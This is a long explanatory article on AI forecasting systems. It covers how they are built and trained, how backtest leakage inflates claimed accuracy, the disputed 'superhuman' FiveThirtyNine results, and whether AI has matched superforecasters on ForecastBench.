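In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten describes trying an AI forecaster that the company FutureSearch gave him access to. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the sort of result that a new philanthropic project called Intercept hopes for. Within two minutes, the system had started three agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, and charged $8.

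The system reached this low figure by listing things that would all have to go right:

- Scientists would have to overcome more than 200 cold-causing viruses, after 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine.
- Intercept's products would need to pass trials and reach the whole country by 2040, although its own plan puts commercialization at least five to seven years away.
- People would have to use nasal sprays regularly to prevent a mild illness, or pay to install air-cleaning equipment.
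- Someone would have to measure the drop, although the US doesn't routinely count colds.

If each condition had a 50% chance and they were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Multiplying the chances this way gives too low an answer because the conditions are related. A spray that worked very well would also attract more users, and a large fall in colds would be easier to measure. The explanation also described the target as extremely difficult "without transformative AI acceleration", but included no estimate of how likely that acceleration was.

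An AI forecaster from another company, Preseen, gave a probability of 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she interpreted an ambiguity in the question. A question like this might refer to the total number of colds, for example, or to the number of people who catch one each year. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can score them until 2040, and the two AI systems may have read many of the same articles and could share the same mistakes.

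### Training models on questions that have resolved

Developers can also train the language model itself to forecast. They ask it about events that happened after its training data ends, so they know the outcomes but the data doesn't include them. The model answers each question several times, a program scores the answers against what happened, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average. This method doesn't require anyone to write examples of good reasoning.

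Turtel and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to improve a model's Brier score on yes-or-no questions. Chandak and colleagues pointed out that bad reasoning will be right about half the time on such questions, and the training will reward it anyway. They instead used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister on 17 July 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, and another removed those that were vague or that the article didn't clearly answer, leaving about 52,000.

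Over 40% of the questions that the second model selected contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

They also had to decide what to reward. The model gives an answer and a probability, q, that the answer is correct. A version of the Brier score gives it 1 − (q − 1)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. Someone with a true chance p of being right expects

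2pq − q²

which is largest when q equals p, so honesty pays. At that point the expected reward is p². For a hard question on which the best guess has a 5% chance, that is only 0.0025, so the model has almost nothing to gain from guessing. Models trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added 1 to the reward for every correct answer. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so honesty still pays, but the 5% guess is now worth 0.0525. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

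Their model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On 302 later questions from news sources it had not trained on, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times larger. It also improved on Metaculus questions but remained behind a few larger models. News articles sometimes report events late, which could make some questions easier than they look.

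Mantic, a company that makes AI forecasters, tried similar training on a bigger model, GPT-OSS-120B. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the work, which used Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines. According to Metaculus, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) on a backtest of questions from 2025. This put it about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's bots have also done well in live tournaments, but they may not have used the trained model.

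Metaculus concluded that this training has brought openly available models up to the level of some leading ones, but not beyond the best. The same training might also improve a leading model, but testing that would require its developer's help.

### Which parts make the most difference?

For a long time, the choice of model mattered most. In the second quarter of 2025, a Metaculus baseline bot running o3 finished 2nd of 96. The best baseline bot finished 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other bot makers' scaffolds improved.

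Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a baseline bot by 5 to 11 points per question, and new models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing that lead by the monthly improvement gives about 6 to 12 months. This estimate covers only the best scaffolds, and some of the top five bots were probably lucky, but several people in the field told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that nine months was too low.

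More complicated scaffolds don't always forecast better. The AI company xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 a question, search tools and a way to run code, and averaged eight forecasts. This method tied with Cassi's much longer process on ForecastBench, although the two used different models. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, also caution that more freedom to search and revise is not in itself evidence that a system forecasts better.

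Metaculus has surveyed bot makers about how they built their bots to find the most useful practices. In the fall 2025 survey, 39 makers replied, including 29 prize winners. Winners' bots made about 28 model calls (requests to a language model) per question, compared with 7 for the others. The bots used these calls for research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the bottom half of the winners spent $0.50.

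The results of the spring 2026 survey, which Metaculus published as *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, were less encouraging. The correlations below can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship between a practice and a bot's score.

| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More model calls | 28 for winners, 7 for others | 0.20 |
| More research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
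| Checking similar questions | 34% of winners, none of the others | 0.34 |
| Limiting extreme forecasts | 0.48 among winners | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates | 0.38 among winners | 0.02 |
| Combining several forecasts | 86% of winners | −0.19 |

Metaculus tested 33 features in spring, and four passed the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce about two such results, and none of the four remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the highest correlation, at 0.42, while moving forecasts away from 50% had a correlation of −0.30.

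Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that a practice works, because bot makers who can afford more model calls can also afford better models. The spring analysis included the makers of only 48 of the 180 bots, and 62% of them had won prizes, partly because winners had to complete the survey to get their prize money. Combining forecasts improved the score when Alur and colleagues changed nothing else, so its negative correlation in spring probably reflects some other difference between the bots.

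Controlled comparisons are more reliable. Metaculus ran eight pairs of baseline bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering, and the bot with more reasoning won in all eight. If the amount of reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, but the pairs weren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions. Metaculus also ran eleven bots with the same model and different search arrangements, and found no clear winner.

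Avoiding simple mistakes may help as much as any of these refinements. The maker of nostreambot found that the bot had lost 80 points by confusing the units on a single question and about 150 by failing to answer ten questions.

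## Did the first claims of human-level AI forecasting hold up?

In 2024 and 2025, several research groups claimed that their AI forecasters were about as accurate as crowds of people, and one group claimed that its system was as accurate as superforecasters. That system did badly when an outsider tested it on new questions, and the more cautious claims remain unproven. Nearly all the claims relied on backtests, which use questions that have already resolved. A backtest produces hundreds of scores in a day, but the scores come out too good if news of the outcome reaches the forecaster, a problem called leakage.

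### From GPT-4 to the "silicon crowd"

Schoenegger and Park tested GPT-4 in 2023 and found that it did no better than always forecasting 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a single model without search forecasts at about the level of chance.

Two papers in 2024 were much more positive. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al.) described a system that searched for news articles before forecasting and came close to human crowds on questions from five forecasting platforms. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al.) found that the combined forecasts of 12 language models were about as accurate as a human crowd's on 31 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

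Thirty-one questions are too few to show that two forecasters are equally good. Suppose the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 from question to question. The average difference over n questions then has a standard error of

0.2 / √n

which is 0.036 for 31 questions, so a true gap of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. It would take 400 questions to bring the standard error down to 0.01, and even then a gap of 0.02 would be only twice that size.

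The claims spread quickly anyway. Ethan Mollick, an AI commentator with more than 200,000 followers, posted about the silicon-crowd paper. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* called the claims in four 2024 papers, including these two, misleading. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and admitted that much of its work would be obsolete if simple programs could already forecast at a superhuman level.

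### FiveThirtyNine

FutureSearch's list also included FiveThirtyNine, a bot that the Center for AI Safety hoped would improve public debate. Phan and colleagues called it superhuman when they announced it in September 2024. The election forecaster Nate Silver had recently guessed that AI would need another 15 or 20 years to reach that level.

The bot was GPT-4o with a long prompt and a search engine. It wrote search queries, summarized the key facts from the articles, listed reasons for and against the event, and weighed them. It then allowed for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, gave a tentative probability, checked it and gave a final one. It gave Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

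Phan and colleagues backtested their bot on 177 Metaculus questions that had resolved after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data supposedly ended. They set the search engine to return only articles from before a chosen date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7% (± 1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. If accuracy means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the bot got about one more question right than the crowd. This measure also treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally good.

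The center's technical report gave Brier scores as well:

| Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, original forecasts | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |

The bot's original forecasts were less accurate than the crowd's. They became more accurate only after Platt scaling, the formula that moves forecasts away from 50%, which the researchers did not apply to the crowd's forecasts. Crowd forecasts also tend to be too close to 50%, so a fair comparison would have adjusted both or neither. Under the same assumption as before, the standard error for 177 questions is 0.015, about three times the larger of the two gaps between the bot and the crowd.

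### The replication and the word "superhuman"

Danny Halawi, the earlier paper's lead author, ran FiveThirtyNine's public code on 324 other questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141, which put the bot about midway between the crowd and someone who always says 50%. Halawi published this in a thread on X, not in a paper, and some readers wanted a second person to check the method. But he had used the developers' own prompts and search code, and his question set was almost twice as large as theirs.

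People who tried the public version also got odd forecasts. In mid-September 2024, one user asked whether Jimmy Carter would reach his 100th birthday, two weeks away. The bot gave a 35% chance, even after the user told it the date and that Carter was alive, while traders on the prediction market Manifold gave 95%. Carter did reach 100. Another user got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040, although any weapon Iran had before 2030 would count for both. Phan and colleagues had warned that the bot's forecasts were sometimes inconsistent and that it did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve.

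They also defended the word "superhuman", arguing that a crowd of forecasters beats nearly every individual in it, so a bot that matches the crowd is superhuman in the same sense. They compared this to researchers calling image classifiers superhuman on a standard test, even though specially altered pictures can fool the classifiers. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but superforecasters consistently beat ordinary crowds, so matching a crowd doesn't mean matching the best forecasters. One of the developers responded to the charge of leakage by saying they had removed contaminated articles more rigorously than the critics assumed.

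### Leakage through the model's memory

A language model may have read about the outcome of a test question during training. The cutoff dates that developers publish for training data are only approximate. Halawi pointed out that GPT-4o could name the speaker of the US House of Representatives elected in late October 2023, an event covered by one of FiveThirtyNine's test questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that GPT-4o answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit. The paper recommends testing only on events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

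A vague memory is enough to spoil a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a contaminated forecast as a mixture:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 (no memory of the outcome) to 1 (perfect memory). The mixture multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have forecast 30% for an event that happened, scoring 0.49. With w = 0.3, the forecast rises only to 51%, which wouldn't look like cheating, but the score falls to 0.24. With w = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the improvement that perfect memory would give. The score improves most for surprising outcomes, because the forecast without memory would have been furthest off.

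Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. It removed more of the advantage on business questions (91%) than on politics and geopolitics (33%), probably because elections and wars get so much coverage.

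Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the problem, because at least 98% of their explanations didn't mention later events. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events least often in their explanations and had the largest remaining advantage, 0.097 against 0.067 for the others.

To check whether the earlier questions were easier, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that couldn't have been in either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23.

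That difference may not all be leakage, because a model with newer training data also has more legitimate background knowledge. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have seen the answers. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061, which is nearly the size of DeepSeek's lead. Li, Li and Cong tested four Claude models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without search and found no advantage on older questions. But the models did worse on heavily traded questions than on lightly traded ones only when the outcomes were too recent to be in their training data, which suggests that memory did help with prominent events.

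### Leakage through search

Search engines let users limit results by date, but the dates are often wrong. A critic of FiveThirtyNine searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to pages from before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. One of the bot's test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024.

Even a correctly dated page can leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and found an article on how the Electoral College works, which probably ranked highly because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before the pandemic likewise brought up the city's virology institute.

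FiveThirtyNine's code did discard articles that obviously contained information from after the forecast date. Such a filter misses some of these articles, and removing the others can also give the AI an unfair advantage. Suppose an article from March argues that an attack is unlikely, and its publisher adds news of the attack in April. Someone forecasting in March would have read the argument and perhaps believed it. In the backtest, the filter removes the whole article, so the AI never sees the misleading argument.

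Alur and colleagues used a language model to check the search results in their backtest of AIA Forecaster, Bridgewater's system, for information from after the forecast date. They estimated that about 1.65% of the results contained some. If leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 50 results for a question would have a better than even chance of seeing at least one leak. People reviewed 502 of the language model's decisions and found that it had caught 16 of 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms.

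### Leakage through the choice of questions

Choosing forecasting questions after they have resolved can reveal their answers. Suppose a platform asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest. The question could have resolved by then only if she had died, so a forecaster who knows the year of the test can answer correctly without any skill.

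Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi's test questions and at least 10% of those in another benchmark. Scoring 0 instead of 0.20 on 3.8% of questions would improve a forecaster's average by 0.0076, which is more than either gap between FiveThirtyNine and the crowd in the developers' test.

Questions written from old news articles have a different problem. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the wording of a question can reveal its answer. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple programs that exploited such clues correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same set.

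When questions come from prediction markets, a model may be copying the crowd's forecasts. For example, Manifold users had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read their forecasts can match the crowd by repeating them, without any forecasting skill.

A backtest that covers a single period can also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all resolve yes if one candidate wins a 50–50 election and no if the other wins. A forecaster that says 50% on every question scores 0.25. One that bets everything on a single candidate scores either 0 or 1, which is worse on average, but if it guesses right it will top the rankings. Paleka and colleagues were unsure whether existing AI forecasters behave this way. They also had no proof that fixing all these flaws would lower the claimed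 performance, but they had good reasons not to trust the claims yet.

### AIA Forecaster and the superforecasters

Alur and colleagues took more care to avoid leakage than earlier groups and made a larger claim, that their system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They backtested it on ForecastBench questions that superforecasters had already forecast and on a harder set they compiled from a prediction market, using Brier scores to measure accuracy.

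| Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecaster median | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 498 from ForecastBench | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| 602 from a later ForecastBench set | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
| 76 ForecastBench questions from markets | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| 322 harder market questions, on five dates each | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |

The lead of 0.0034 on the 498 questions could easily be due to chance. On the harder questions, which covered politics, economics and technology, the system was less accurate than the market price. Combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. Alur and colleagues took this as a sign that the system had found information the traders lacked, but leaked articles could have the same effect.

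In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran a live test on 64 market questions, where leakage was impossible. Their system scored close to the market, but they said 64 questions were too few to tell the two apart. By the earlier rule of thumb, the standard error would be 0.025. The report shows a strong system, but the live test included no superforecasters, so the claim that the system equals them still depends on the backtests.

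### Stricter backtests

Researchers have since built backtests that block more of these routes. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, set 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, later than the known or estimated training cutoffs of the models they tested. Those models could search two sources:

- An archive of about 20 million news pages that a web crawler had saved before that date, so the pages can't contain anything later.
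- The live web, with a language model checking each page for later information. It saw neither the question nor the answer, and withheld 16% of pages.

Searching the archive alone gave the models about four-fifths of the improvement they got from using both sources, so leaked web pages can't explain most of the gain. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had Brier scores of roughly 0.18. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, most models were about as accurate as the market price, and three were slightly more accurate.

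This test has weaknesses too. It has only 54 questions, and the agents that wrote some of them could see the outcomes. In an earlier run, which used questions dated 1 March and limited each model to 20 searches or page requests per question, two of the three models did worse with the archive.

Wang and colleagues also criticize rival designs. The filter in Agentic Time Machine reads the answer before selecting what to remove, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast because the forecast had turned out to be right. Hindcast keeps only questions for which earlier Reddit posts strongly favored the side that won, which makes the question set easier.

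Zhang and Stadie approach the problem from the other end and try to measure how much a model's memory has inflated a score. They proved that nobody can do this from the forecasts and outcomes alone, because fresher knowledge and leaked answers produce the same pattern. A researcher needs one outside reference, and they suggest two:

- **A known cutoff.** Honest skill should change gradually with time, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of scores at that date is therefore a sign of leakage.
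- **A clean model.** A second model that can't have seen the answers shows how much scores change between earlier and later questions without leakage. Any extra change in the first model is leakage, provided that both models' honest knowledge ages in the same way.

When Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in models, both methods found them. The researchers then checked leading models and found one clear case of leakage at a cutoff. The usual before-and-after comparison suggested that five other models were contaminated, but the new methods found no significant leakage in them. Stadie also worked on AIA Forecaster, so he has an interest in backtests being usable. The methods assume a model that can't search, so they would not detect the leaked articles that worried FiveThirtyNine's critics.

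### What a backtest can still show

Leakage usually helps the forecaster, so a poor result in a backtest is more believable than a good one. AIA Forecaster's loss to the market on the harder questions is better evidence than its tie with superforecasters, because any leaks would probably have narrowed that loss.

Backtests are also useful for comparing two versions of a system, as long as both are equally exposed to leaks. This is true when the versions differ only in how they combine forecasts, but not when they differ in how they search, because a better search tool will also be better at finding leaked articles. Alur and colleagues could trust their finding that search helps because it held up on the 64 live questions.

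A backtest is least reliable when two forecasters' scores are very close. If the answers to just five of the 498 ForecastBench questions had leaked to AIA Forecaster, and each leak had improved its score on that question by 0.34, the leaks would account for its whole lead over the superforecasters.

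## Have AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench?

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In July 2026, the institute reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best systems are certainly close, but it is harder to say whether they are equal, because the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different questions.

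### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 questions for AI systems to forecast. Under the design Karger and colleagues described, developers receive the questions only 24 hours before forecasts are due, which leaves no time for people to answer them by hand.

Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and Wikipedia records. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. Entrants forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years away. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September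 2025.

The overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 resolved dataset questions. A few surprising market outcomes can therefore noticeably change their overall score.

The institute keeps separate leaderboards:

- **Baseline** is for language models on their own, without search, a scaffold or market prices.
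- **Tournament** allows any method, and entrants see each market question's price from about ten days before the forecast is due. A system joins this leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, because the institute found that rankings were unreliable before then.
- **Preliminary** covers only dataset questions and ranks a system once 225 of them have resolved, usually after about ten days.

Early ForecastBench rankings can be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three had dropped behind, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

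### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, so the institute adjusts them for difficulty. Suppose a superforecaster in 2024 and an AI forecaster in 2026 each answer one market question, and both events happen:

| | Superforecaster, 2024 | AI forecaster, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 40% | 90% |
| Forecast | 50% | 80% |
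| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Brier score of the market price | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Difference | −0.11 | +0.03 |

The AI has a much better Brier score only because its question was easy. It did worse than the market, whereas the superforecaster did better. ForecastBench therefore subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. It then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions, so the result looks like an ordinary Brier score.

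Dataset questions have no market price. For these, the institute estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty at the same time:

Brier score = forecaster's average error + question's difficulty + chance

This works if some forecasters answered both old and new questions. Suppose superforecasters beat model X by 0.04 on the 2024 questions, and a newer model Y beats X by 0.03 on the 2025 questions. Superforecasters would then be about 0.01 better than Y, even though they and Y never answered the same questions.

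But each comparison in such a chain adds uncertainty. If the two comparisons each have a standard error of 0.01, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.014, which is larger than the gap. Model X's knowledge also goes out of date, so Y may beat X partly because X has got worse. To limit this, the institute stops using models to estimate difficulty a year after their training data ends.

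In the institute's simulations, forecaster rankings based on the adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on ordinary Brier scores.

### From a clear lead to "likely parity"

In 2024, the institute asked 39 superforecasters to forecast a sample of 200 questions and used the median forecast for each question. These medians had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the median of 500 members of the public (0.121). The superforecasters' lead was very unlikely to be due to chance.

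By October 2025, the public had fallen from 2nd to 22nd place, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They estimated that the best AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year and extended that trend to predict when AI would catch up. The institute updated this projection twice:

| Results | Best AI entry | Superforecasters' lead | Projected parity |
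|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.026 | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.020 | November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Grok 4.20 (preview) and Cassi | 0.017 | November 2026 |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 (preview) and Cassi | 0.017 | March 2027 |
| July 2026 | Cassi | Not statistically significant | – |

The projections were very uncertain. The October estimate had a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and even that range depended on progress staying linear.

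The choice of scale also affected them. In March, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. Superforecasters scored 70.6 and the best AI systems 67.9. Steady improvement in the Brier score is uneven improvement in the index, so switching to the index moved the projected date for AI to match superforecasters from March to May 2027, although nobody's accuracy had changed. Kučinskas and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the index gives forecasters the same incentive for honesty as the Brier score. On a single question, the index depends only on the unsquared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration.

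Index scores from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though their forecasts were two years old. It fell because newly resolved questions raised the average difficulty, which the benchmark adds back to everyone's score.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This result came earlier than projected in March, but within the projections' confidence intervals. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

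Cassi had also passed the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considered this more important than the dataset results. Dataset questions mostly involve looking up a lot of figures, which AI does very well, while market questions often need judgment about events with no close precedent.

### Why a high p-value doesn't prove equality

For each leading AI system, the institute calculated a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. The usual threshold for statistical significance is a p-value below 0.05, so none of these gaps was statistically significant.

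But a test can also fail to find a gap because it isn't precise enough. Suppose an AI system is truly 0.01 worse than the superforecasters, and the measured gap has a standard error of 0.01, about the uncertainty in the superforecasters' original 2024 score. The measured gap would be significant only if it exceeded 0.0165, which would happen about 26% of the time. The other 74% of the time, the institute would describe the weaker system as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

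With the same standard error, a p-value of 0.41 would mean the AI's measured score was about 0.002 worse. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.017 better to 0.022 worse, which would include a gap as large as the one in January 2026. A p-value of 0.15 would mean a measured gap of about 0.010, or nearly eight months of AI progress at the October 2025 rate.

To show that two forecasters are equal, researchers have to choose the largest gap they would treat as negligible. If they chose 0.005, the confidence interval for the difference in scores would have to lie entirely between -0.005 and 0.005. That would take a standard error of about 0.0025, which requires roughly 16 times as many questions as a standard error of 0.01.

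The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged much of this uncertainty. It said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, that many confidence intervals overlapped, and that rankings could change as more questions resolved. It also said that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts was becoming less reliable.

Others repeated the result with fewer qualifications. The Hindustan Times reported that the analysis suggested AI systems had reached parity, and in November Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited ForecastBench as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explained that parity meant only that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier, he had written that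 AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, responded to the institute's announcement within about a week. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, argued that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with a 2024 snapshot of human performance.

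One problem with the old snapshot is that AI developers have had two years to study the format and can practice on similar questions, since the dataset templates and their sources are public. The superforecasters were seeing the format for the first time.

Another is that developers can keep entering new systems until one gets lucky. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reported that several superforecasters raised this in an institute survey. Suppose 20 systems are each truly 0.01 worse than the superforecasters, and their scores have independent standard errors of 0.01. Each has about a 16% chance of appearing to be ahead, so the chance that at least one does is about 97%. In practice the chance would be lower because the systems answer many of the same questions, so the errors in their scores are correlated.

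The age of the comparison could also put AI at a disadvantage. If traders now use AI to help set prices, the market may be harder to beat than it was in 2024, so an AI system would need more skill to get the same adjusted score. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Good Judgment also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is only partly right. According to Karger and colleagues, about halfway through the nine-day exercise, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. But an average of only eight people answered each question, compared with the 16 or more that Good Judgment says it normally uses. They also couldn't revise their forecasts over the following weeks, which superforecasters usually do. The 2024 score may therefore understate what a full team can achieve.

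The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, in favor of the humans. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that it compared a single AI model with the median of a group of people, which benefits from averaging. This objection is weaker for the 2026 leaders, because Cassi and xAI also combine several forecasts.

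Good Judgment's remaining complaint was that some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It would prefer questions that decision-makers ask, which often have little data behind them. ForecastBench also covers only yes-or-no questions, while most of Good Judgment's clients want to know how likely each of several outcomes is, or how large a number will be.

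The market questions resolved so far support part of this complaint. The price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% on about half of them, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). The Brier score hardly separates forecasters on near-certain questions, so including many of them makes it easier for two forecasters to look equal.

### Copying the market price

On market questions, an AI system can do well by repeating the price it has been shown. Bastani and colleagues found that forecasts from GPT-4.5, the highest-ranked AI system at the time, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price.

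Basic models do much better when they are given the price. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without it. A typical model has a Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. But copying the price exactly would score about 70.9, so these models usually made the forecast worse when they departed from the price.

Human forecasters could also use the market prices. The superforecasters' 90 market questions all came with a price, and one superforecaster explained a forecast by saying the current price of 36% seemed about right. Starting from the price is sensible, so the useful question is how much a forecaster improves on it.

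Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, tried to measure this and published the code. The analysis covered 527 entries, including the superforecasters and many old or weak models. Dominus concluded that 442 entries did worse than the price they had been given, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

That conclusion is too strong, partly because the analysis compared entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, about ten days after the price they had been shown. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entry that copied the older price exactly would appear to lose to the market. In a separate comparison, Dominus found that 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying the price they were shown, though some of those 69 may have been lucky.

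Second, the correction made it almost impossible for an entry to succeed. Some correction is necessary with so many tests, but under the one Dominus used, an entry that passed alone would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001. Dominus calculated the p-values by redrawing each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot produce a value below 0.0005. No system, however good, could have passed unless at least five others had also reached that minimum.

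Before the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat even the later price:

| | Lead over the later market price | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.0220 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0173 | 0.017 |

Dominus argued that the superforecasters' and Cassi's results deserved attention without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for a high ranking probably based on many of the same questions. Testing the top entry on the scores that put it there makes it look better than it is.

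Still, both results suggest that these forecasters add information beyond the market price, and most other entries clearly don't. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is much less certain. The lead is 0.0047, and the confidence intervals Dominus reports imply a standard error of about 0.012.

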